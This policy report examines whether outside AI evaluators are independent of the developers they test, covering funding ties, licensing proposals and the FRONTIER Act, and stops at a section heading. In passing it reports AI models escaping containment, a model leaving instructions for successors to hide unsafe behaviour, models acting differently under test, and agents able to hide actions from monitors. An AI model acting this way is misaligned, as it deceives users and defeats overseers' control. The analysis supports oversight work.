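# Separating AI developers from the firms that evaluate them, and whether the separation survives mergers

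## Who checks AI developers, and what independence means

AI evaluation means testing AI models, and the safety practices of the companies that build them, to find out what the models can do and what harm they might cause. A *developer* is a company that trains and releases AI models; a frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, builds the most capable ones. Developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and classes 68 per cent of the evaluations as internal. Outside evaluation is limited, the same organisations evaluate several developers, and some developers help to fund the organisations that evaluate them.

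Outside evaluation became a political question in 2026. That summer, it emerged that OpenAI's models had escaped containment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI software. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Six companies then signed a White House document. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), nobody had settled how to fund these evaluators, how much they would see or how they would report.

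An AI developer that needs an outside assessment before releasing a model might hire an evaluation firm with the right skills. The developer owns no part of the evaluator, but one of the evaluator's shareholders is the cloud provider that rents the developer its computers and earns more the sooner the model goes on sale. The cloud provider doesn't have to pressure the evaluator, because the evaluator's managers can work out which result their shareholder would prefer. Should the law forbid this arrangement? And could a ban survive consolidation, meaning the mergers, minority investments and hiring deals that bring separate firms under fewer owners?

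A rule of *structural separation* would forbid common ownership or control of firms that carry on two specified activities, such as developing AI and evaluating it. Under *functional separation*, which is milder, one firm keeps both activities but divides their staff, management, data or accounts. For example, a cloud company that owns an evaluation business might give it managers who do not answer to the sales department.

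In this report, an *evaluator* is any organisation that tests AI models or a developer's safety practices. An *auditor* is an evaluator that gives a formal opinion on whether a developer meets a standard or its own stated commitments. A model test might measure whether one particular system can help a novice make a pathogen, and the result is out of date once the next system arrives. An auditor checks whether the company guards its models against theft, or whether its staff followed the safety policy it published. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside evaluation today as predominantly "model-centric" and contrasts it with assessment of the whole organisation, including security and governance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators have never had access to a developer's live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to judge whether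 internal safeguards are good enough. The law has begun to require audits. Under Illinois's SB 315, large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the statute.

Independence probably matters more in an audit than in a model test. A second team with the same access can repeat a test and catch a slanted result, but an audit is based on interviews and internal records that outsiders will never see, so readers mostly have to trust the auditor.

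### Six ties that can bias an evaluator

A conflict of interest is a tie of money, ownership, employment or prior work that could bias an evaluator's judgement. Six kinds of tie recur in disputes about AI evaluators: ownership, revenue, selection, access to models and computing power, control over publication, and the movement of staff.

*Ownership* covers equity, debt and any other financial stake whose value depends on another firm's fortunes. The developer may hold a stake in the evaluator, or a third firm may be a common owner, with stakes in both. Individual assessors can also have a stake. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points to assessors who come from AI companies with shares that they cannot yet sell. They would lose money if their own report exposed problems that lowered the share price.

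The *revenue* tie is easiest to see at Accenture, a consulting company. In September 2026, Anthropic chose it as its first embedded assessor, an outside evaluator whose staff work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. NPR reported that Accenture also has a business relationship with a different part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's tools in large companies. An unwelcome report could therefore cost Accenture more than the evaluation fee. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?"

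*Selection* is the power to decide whether there is an outside evaluation and who does it. OpenAI's safety framework provides for outside evaluation if the company deems that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 25 per cent on third-party replication of evaluations. When the developer both chooses and pays the evaluator, the arrangement is developer-pays, and it encourages evaluator shopping, in which the developer picks whoever seems likely to be most lenient. Even an evaluator that charges nothing depends on the developer to invite it back.

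The developer controls *access* to the model being tested. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ultimately received four days. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Evaluators can also benefit from access. METR, the best-known nonprofit evaluator, disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of developers' computing power give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. NPR reported both disclosures, and the evaluators deserve credit for making them.

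The evaluator Apollo Research works inside OpenAI under a contract that gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo publishes. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined. This last term matters most because it lets readers see where the gaps are. METR accepted a similar condition for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed companies rather than single models. Each participating company approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

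The *movement of staff* also ties evaluators to developers. Koivula and Tlaie note that assessors may later take jobs at the companies they assessed, much as regulators move to firms they once oversaw. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has written that METR competes directly with the developers for the same people. No rule will remove this tie soon. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise to evaluate these systems will probably have crossed paths with the people who build them. But having worked at a developer does not always make someone lenient. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on Apollo's board, complains in public that the companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators.

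Structural separation, as defined above, removes only the ownership tie. A separately owned evaluator can still depend on one client's fees, wait for that client's invitation and submit its drafts to that client for redaction. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked for broader conditions in a public letter of 18 September 2026, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They wrote that, at a minimum, frontier developers should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership on the same day. Given NPR's account of Accenture's other work for Anthropic, the partnership seems hard to reconcile with the condition about other business, unless "significant" sets a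 high bar. The letter's minimum conditions allow an ordinary fee and do not cover selection, access or publication.

### The evaluators in late 2026

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a 501(c)(3) charity in Berkeley, California. It relies on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses gifts that employees of frontier developers make or direct. Its funders include the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has nevertheless questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A rule about shareholdings would not address his objection, because a charity has no shares.

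On 14 August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. CNBC compared this with the $13.6 million in total contributions that METR reported to the US tax authority for 2024. Donors may pay out a commitment over several years, so METR's yearly budget has not necessarily grown fivefold. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

Transluce, also a nonprofit, is less wary of earned income. In its appeal to donors, *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, it reports that earned revenue makes up about 20 per cent of its funding and that it plans to grow this into a sustainable business.

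Apollo Research is no longer a nonprofit, though press reports still tend to group it with them. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had given it a legal home, to become a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It raised a seed round led by the venture firm 50Y. It reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put its mission first. Kokotajlo holds that seat, and a second will be reserved on the same terms once the board grows to six.

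METR and Apollo both cite independence, but METR refuses payment from developers while Apollo generally insists on it. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out a policy of charging fair market value, on the ground that a working evaluation industry should pay evaluators fairly, as established industries do. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and recuses any employee with a financial interest in the company under evaluation. The policy is stricter than most, but its four published conflict rules do not cover product sales. Apollo now also sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents, and has given priority to customers at the frontier of building or using such agents, some of whom could be developers it evaluates.

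Vals AI, a start-up founded in 2024, tests models on tasks from law, finance and software. In August 2026 it announced a $40 million funding round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and by October it had grown from eight employees to roughly 30. Model developers pay for the tests. Co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares this to a student paying the College Board to take the SAT, Inc. Russia reported. The comparison is slightly too favorable to Vals AI, because a developer can switch to a rival evaluator more easily than an American student can switch examiners.

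Accenture is a listed company whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work at Anthropic. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year from each, far more than METR's $71 million in total pledges. The agreement is not exclusive, and Anthropic says the funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

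Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, is one of four evaluators that OpenAI signed up in November 2026, alongside Apollo, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for its work for OpenAI is the developer's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings, so its role is close to a consultant's. Schellman comes from the older trade of certifying companies against published security and management standards, which is closer to auditing than to model testing.

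Governments also run evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department. Neither has shareholders or needs developers' fees, and they can find problems that developers miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. But both institutes worked with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, so OpenAI still chose its evaluators and controlled their access.

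Public bodies can also acquire ties to the AI industry by delegating evaluations to private companies. In February 2025 the US institute authorised Scale AI as the first outside company to evaluate models on its behalf, under an agreement that let developers choose whether to share their results with AI safety institutes. Scale AI's main business was providing training data for AI, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Several US legislatures have since taken up a more formal kind of delegation, in which the government licenses or designates private bodies called independent verification organizations (IVOs) to carry out assessments.

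### Who controls the means of testing

An evaluator with no financial ties to a developer may still depend on someone else's computers. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) build their definition of independent evaluation around this problem in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* The definition has three requirements, and an evaluation must meet all of them. Evaluators must use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier. They must also have the practical capability to run and repeat the tests, and an institution durable enough to keep going.

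Adan and colleagues use it to derive a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power includes design authority, which is control over what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test requires. Access covers the terms of use, such as time limits, renewal and conditions on publishing. Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the setting where people will use the system. Independence is whether evaluators can choose their targets without a provider's approval, publish freely, continue from one model release to the next, and probe hard without risking their access. The framework produces descriptive categories, not a numerical score.

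Adan and colleagues applied it to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Three researchers coded each case separately, then resolved their disagreements. Only Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti in South Africa held both kinds of authority, and only they reached high independence. Sunbird AI ran its tests on computing power paid for by a foundation grant, while SAfriSenti used its institutions' own hardware and some rented cloud time. Projects that African researchers designed but ran on credits from cloud companies or model developers reached partial independence. One of these, the Uhura benchmark, tested OpenAI's models using free credits from OpenAI.

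Adan and colleagues also coded the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises, to check whether poverty explains why some institutes did not run models. National income cannot fully explain it. Kenya's institute wrote new tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation for one exercise, but the records credit the lead institute with running them. Canada is much richer than Kenya, and its institute did not run a model in any documented exercise either, although the records do not show whether it wanted a larger part.

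Adan and colleagues acknowledge that twelve cases show only a pattern and that the result is partly true by definition, since their definition of independence includes the capability to run tests. Beyond that definition, the cases show that control over the design alone never raised a project above partial independence.

The coding rules can also be applied outside Africa. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, because no provider can withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they count a provider's credits only in part. By that standard, METR's donations would count in its favour and its free tokens against it, though Adan and colleagues did not assess METR. If the evaluator in the opening example ran its tests on the cloud provider's machines, on terms the provider could end at will, it would depend on that provider even if the provider owned none of its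 shares, so a ban on shared ownership would not remove the dependence.

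## The case for separate verifiers licensed by government

A government licence could cover more of an evaluator's ties to developers than a ban on shared ownership would. Officials could ask who funds, staffs and supplies an evaluator before it assessed anyone, and revoke its licence if the answers changed. Supporters want private organisations to do the checking and the government to decide what counts as safe enough, with the developer doing neither.

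### Why they reject both agencies and self-assessment

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first circulated the idea in 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes two problems that are in tension. The first is a *technical deficit*. A legislature can require an AI system to be robust or unbiased, but it can't easily turn those requirements into pass-or-fail tests. Governments have mostly handed that job to private standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's standard on managing AI calls for a business to adopt a responsible-AI policy, choose objectives such as fairness and assess its impacts, but the business still has to work out what fairness means and how to measure it.

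Letting private bodies set the standards also creates a *democratic deficit*. In 1836 a private body, the Franklin Institute, wrote safety standards for the steam boilers that kept exploding on American riverboats. This didn't need a vote, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. But people disagree about how much risk to accept in return for more useful AI, and about what makes a hiring system discriminatory. Hadfield and Clark think accountable governments should settle such questions. Most of the engineers on ISO's committees work for companies that will adopt the standards. The public also has to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen standards and had to agree not to share copies. Self-assessment has the same defect, because developers do valuable safety research but answer for it to their own managers and boards.

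Hadfield and Clark propose a *regulatory market*. The government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or as a principle. It licenses several private regulators that can show they will achieve that outcome, and every company in the industry must buy the services of one of them. Companies can switch between regulators, which compete on price and efficiency but, in theory, not on leniency, because a regulator that misses the government's target loses its licence. A private regulator of self-driving cars might use machine learning on data from the vehicles to identify driving that raises the risk of an accident. Hadfield and Clark expect the fees to attract investment in testing tools that they doubt the public sector would build.

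China complicates the technical half of this argument because its standards administration has written concrete tests for generative AI. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. Hadfield and Clark discuss these rules and add that nobody yet knows how they affect the quality and cost of the systems. So a state can write technical rules quickly, but it is less clear whether it can write good ones. A refusal rate is much easier to measure than whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

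Dean Ball, a fellow at the policy organisation Fathom when he wrote *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has a more political objection to a public regulator. He accepts that AI companies might capture a central agency, but worries more about other industries and professions. Lawyers, media companies, hospitals and schools may all see AI as a threat to their business, and a single agency with power over AI would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow it down.

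Agencies also adopt new technology slowly, and Congress can leave them short of money even when both parties support their work. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls often won bipartisan support, yet the bureau had outdated computer systems and too little money to enforce the controls properly. Ball grants that the British and American AI institutes have, by most accounts, hired experts successfully. CAISI's discovery of security flaws in ChatGPT Agent also suggests that governments can hire capable staff.

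Under Ball's scheme, a government commission licenses several private bodies, and developers choose whether to join one. Each body publishes technical standards and audits its members every year. A certified developer is protected from tort suits (claims for compensation for injury or loss) when a customer's misuse of its model causes the harm. It keeps ordinary liability for its own conduct, including when a model escapes its internal systems and harms outsiders. A developer that behaves recklessly or deceitfully loses the protection.

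Ball's safeguard against evaluator shopping is a form of collective punishment. If a lenient verifier certifies two developers and one of them causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the verifier's licence. Both developers then lose their protection from lawsuits, so each has a reason to avoid a verifier known for laxity. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt to use. If two or three verifiers served all frontier developers, revoking one licence could immediately expose half the industry to lawsuits, and a commission might well be unwilling to do that.

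### Builder, tester and standard-setter

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter should be three separate entities. A company that tests its own systems has an incentive to pass them. A less discussed problem is that a tester that writes its own standard can set it at a level its paying clients already meet.

Supporters of licensing disagree about who should set the standards developers must meet. Under Ball's proposal, private bodies would write the technical standards and certify developers against them. Hadfield and Clark would have the government set the required outcome and the private regulator set the detailed requirements. Fathom also wants the government to set the outcome, because a rule about audit methods does not settle how safe is safe enough. It criticises OpenAI's policy blueprint for letting each developer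 hire its own auditor with no licensing system, and for having CAISI set only the audit methodology.

Fathom and Ball also disagree about whether verification should be mandatory. Ball wants a voluntary scheme that competes with the existing courts. Fathom would keep verification voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property, but considers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control too dangerous for it to be optional. Fathom also wants verifiers to examine the models with their own tools, which it compares to crash-testing a car, and not just check whether developers have kept their promises.

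The agreement among these authors is weaker evidence than it looks because they largely belong to one school of thought. Ball names Hadfield and Clark's paper as one of his main inspirations, and Fathom gave Ball a fellowship. Clark's employer would also be among the first companies to buy a verifier's services.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would write much of this model into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and a referral to two House committees. The bill does not seem to have advanced since. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026),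 which surveys legislation through October, still lists it as introduced. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The Act covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Whether heavier duties apply depends on the size of the company and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months.

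| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Mandatory outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

Sorting companies into tiers partly follows Ball, who argued for regulating companies because models change almost weekly. But a company must meet both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $10 billion before selling anything would stay in the lowest tier, however dangerous its models. The official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

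Section 4(c) requires a large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework. The auditor does not need a licence, but neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must get timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, and its report must list the people who did the work and any conflicts of interest they have. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

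Read literally, the ban on financial interests does not apply when a third company, such as a cloud provider, owns shares in both the developer and the auditor, because neither of those two has a stake in the other. The Act also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract alongside the audit would count. A developer could hire a firm in Accenture's position and argue that ordinary business is not a financial interest.

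Firms would have to meet a stricter test to carry out the continuing assessment. Section 3(c) gives a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to write rules for licensing IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole, report its sources of money, and audit its staff and leadership for ties to the industry. If a material change, such as a takeover, later compromised that independence, the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence.

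An evaluator with a cloud provider among its shareholders could therefore satisfy the audit clause and still fail to get a licence if the Under Secretary counted cloud providers as part of the industry, which the FRONTIER Act also leaves open. The rules will also have to address how verifiers are paid. A very large developer must retain its own verifier, so the fees will presumably come from the industry the verifier has to be independent of. Section 5 does not repeat the audit clause's ban on fees that depend on the findings, so the Under Secretary would have to add one by regulation.

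The verifier judges whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, including for models that the developer uses only internally. A company that followed a weak framework could still get a clean report from the yearly audit. The verifier can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer may impose only narrowly tailored security rules, and the verifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report.

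The verifier must report at least once every six months, and must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Under the Act, the developer could redact only the public version, and the Under Secretary could review redactions that looked excessive. Contracts like Apollo's with OpenAI, by contrast, let the developer ask for redactions before outsiders read the findings. The verifier's lead assessor must also certify that the report omits nothing material and that the verifier has no conflicts of interest, as the regulations define them.

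After each report, the developer has fourteen days to tell the verifier what it will do about any recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. If the verifier later learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must file a supplementary report within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a finding. This power seems especially useful against a lenient verifier, because a second verifier could expose its errors.

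The standard that verifiers apply is less impressive. They must decide whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the Act defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Each applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods for measuring mitigation, and the Under Secretary approves them. So a private firm would decide how many expected deaths a useful product can justify, within limits that an official had accepted. Hadfield and Clark wanted governments to make this kind of choice, but the Act largely delegates it. The Act also leaves Fathom's distinction between tester and standard-setter rather unclear.

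Section 7 would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report every year on how many verifiers hold licences, whether they can meet demand, how independent they are of the AI industry and what threatens that independence. It could recommend changes but not impose them. Because it works for Congress, it could criticise the Commerce Department for licensing a verifier too close to its clients.

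### What changed between June and July

The bill grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft would have had CAISI license verifiers and authorised $100 million for it per fiscal year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The July bill does not mention CAISI. It assigns licensing to a new Under Secretary, an office created in a single line of its definitions, and authorises no money. Developers' registration fees may cover only the cost of running the register.

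An authorisation is only permission to spend, and Congress might never have provided the $100 million. The Commerce Department could also find money elsewhere in its budget. But the change still weakens supporters' most important argument for licensing, that private verifiers spare the government from building its own technical expertise. The government would still need staff with the expertise to judge whether a verifier's methods work and whether it is really independent. Ball's complaint about the Bureau of Industry and Security would apply to an unfunded licensing office in the same department.

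The bill also changed how dangerous models are handled. Under the June draft, as Fathom described it, a verifier would alert the attorneys general, who could ask a court to intervene. Under the July bill, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model by emergency order, initially for up to 45 days. A verifier's finding could therefore take a product off the market within days, which gives verifiers more power and gives developers more reason to look for a lenient verifier.

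The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Section 9 of the July bill, which has no end date, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists Illinois's SB 315 among the targets, so the federal audit would replace the Illinois one. California's and Connecticut's schemes leave verification voluntary and might survive. If the federal office then failed for lack of money, states could not impose their own audit requirements instead.

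### Too few people outside the industry

A licensing system needs qualified applicants, but Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the staff of frontier developers. Many of these people know each other socially and think alike about which risks matter. The Under Secretary would have to decide how strictly to interpret "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", since a strict reading could exclude most people who understand frontier models and a loose one would admit almost anybody.

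The shortage could also keep the mandate from taking effect. A very large developer's duty to retain a verifier begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with room for the work. If no applicant qualifies, the one-year period never begins and no developer has to be assessed.

Ball foresaw the problem and suggested several remedies. Verifiers' staff could be required to sell their shares in AI companies, people who had recently worked in the industry could be barred from verifiers' boards, and the law could cap the proportion of industry veterans on their staff. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators should stand aside if they or close relatives hold equity in the company they are assessing. They also propose training and certifying new evaluators, and testing them as forensic laboratories test their analysts, where possible by slipping mock cases into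 routine work. Evaluators would not know which cases were mock, so the results might reveal a habit of excusing developers' mistakes.

These measures handle shareholdings well, but they handle friendships and shared assumptions much less well. Kalkar and colleagues admit that ideological conflicts are harder to detect and contain than financial ones, and leave them to further research. A cap on industry veterans would also make the shortage worse at first. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to examine how schools, employers and other users apply AI, as well as catastrophic risk, and that would require many more evaluators. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in the size of the field.

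The objection is weaker against the Act than against a wider scheme. Probably no more than about ten companies would reach the top tier. METR, with fewer than 50 full-time staff, has tested models from several leading developers, so a few hundred competent people might be enough. Not all of them need to have built a frontier model, because other industries already teach people to interview staff, check security and trace who approved a release. The Act also lets a verifier subcontract specialist work if the subcontractor meets the same conflict-of-interest rules. The shortage is of people who can tell whether a dangerous-capability test was any good, and for the next few years most of them will have worked at or with a developer.

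### A verifier that almost nobody can sue

Section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act protects a licensed verifier from lawsuits over any catastrophe that involves a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the verifier caused by wilful misconduct. The victim must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The victim also can't demand the verifier's documents until a court has had the chance to dismiss the claim. A verifier that followed the Act and the Under Secretary's guidance does not count as having committed wilful misconduct.

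The objection is that fear of a lawsuit helps make auditors careful, and the Act removes nearly all of that fear. A verifier that carelessly approved a dangerous model would owe the victims nothing. The Act forbids verifiers from making knowing misrepresentations, but its civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation per day, apply only to developers.

Defenders of the clause can reasonably reply that the $71 million donors have pledged to METR would cover only a small fraction of a $1 billion loss, let alone the claims of hundreds of victims. Once a potential loss exceeds a firm's assets, increasing it does little to make the firm more careful but may well keep it out of the business. Ball recalls that in the 1980s uncertainty over liability made it hard for vaccine makers, day-care providers and others to get insurance. Without some protection, perhaps only the largest consulting firms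 would apply for a licence, and they are the most likely to have other business with developers.

The licence also gives a verifier a reason to take care, because the Under Secretary must revoke it if models the verifier approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards. A verifier can keep its licence only by showing that it identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer did not carry it out. This exception rewards verifiers for documenting the problems they find. But the threat of revocation works only if the Under Secretary has the staff to investigate and there are enough other verifiers to take over the work. Ball's scheme would also give developers a reason to watch their verifier, since they would lose their own legal protection if it lost its licence, whereas under the Act they would only have to find another verifier.

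Even so, the immunity goes further than the argument about scale can justify. The exception covers only death and serious injury. If a verifier deliberately passed a model that then caused $2 billion of damage in a cyberattack, and nobody was hurt, the owners of the damaged property could not sue the verifier. Criminal law on false statements to the government would presumably still apply, but it would not compensate the owners. Congress could keep the immunity for honest mistakes and still allow claims for gross negligence, capped at a fixed multiple of the verifier's fee so that a small firm could survive them.

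Smaller penalties would also help, because an official with few verifiers to choose from will hesitate to revoke a licence. Kalkar and colleagues propose regular reviews of verifiers' work, with some cases picked at random. A verifier that had drawn unsupported conclusions would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failings would get no new assignments until the oversight body had reviewed its status. The Act already tells the Under Secretary to write rules on corrective action, so the office could adopt such penalties without waiting for Congress, but it has no one to carry out the reviews.

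## The case for keeping evaluators close to developers

A verifier with no ties to the AI industry could still miss a dangerous flaw because it didn't know where to look. Many people who test frontier models professionally therefore care more about an evaluator's access than its independence. They want outside staff to work inside the company, reading training records and questioning engineers, and they accept some ties to the developer in exchange, though they don't argue that developers should own their evaluators. They think disclosure, limits on shareholdings and a protected right to publish can manage the ties, while strict separation would mostly keep evaluators away from the evidence.

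### Evidence that stays inside the company

Outside evaluators used to receive a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could do serious harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Apollo thinks testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

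Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes the records of their training more useful to evaluators. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has published findings about one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which began during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An outsider who could only question the finished model would have had little chance of learning this.

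The best evidence for close access comes from a pilot review at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into the company from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The researchers could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass their security limits and act with a user's full permissions. Evaluators who could only put questions to ChatGPT could not have found a gap in an internal monitoring system.

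Access also helps an evaluator judge evidence that the developer has already described. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A later review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, covers Anthropic's claim that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had already saturated most of the relevant tests, so they could no longer measure its limits, and Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees instead. An outsider can learn little from such a survey without knowing who the respondents were, what they were asked to judge and whether an unwelcome answer would have had consequences for them.

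*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that developers cannot earn well-founded trust just by publishing more, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and most readers could not interpret them anyway. Companies in other industries already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers under strict terms, and the paper recommends that AI developers do the same.

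All this supports giving evaluators access, which a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act would also have. But the Act is still a bill, and for now an embedded assessor needs the developer's invitation. Developers worry that an evaluator's staff could take proprietary information to rivals, so they prefer people they trust. The case for closeness is therefore strongest while access depends on developers' consent. If Congress gave evaluators a legal right of entry, they would have much less reason to accept a developer's conditions.

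### Expertise and equipment

Some tests need machines and skills that few organisations outside the large developers have. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it to be highly capable in biology or hacking, so its own researchers tried to produce the most dangerous version they could. Repeating the experiment would have been expensive for outside assessors, so OpenAI instead asked them to review its methods and results over several weeks. Their advice changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

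The review improved the experiment, but OpenAI had chosen which experiment to run. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers, calls this kind of work a confirmatory assessment and distinguishes it from a robustness assessment, in which outsiders apply their own methods. A confirmatory assessment can establish that a developer did its test properly, but it is much less likely to find a danger that the developer never thought to test for. The Forum would let developers bring in assessors at whatever times and depths seem most likely to produce useful results, so developers would choose between the two kinds of assessment.

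Like the FRONTIER Act, *Frontier AI Auditing* would let auditors subcontract work they lack the skills for, and it also suggests consortia. Equipment is harder to share. An evaluator that needs thousands of chips for a realistic experiment will probably borrow them from a developer or a cloud provider.

### Tests that run all the time
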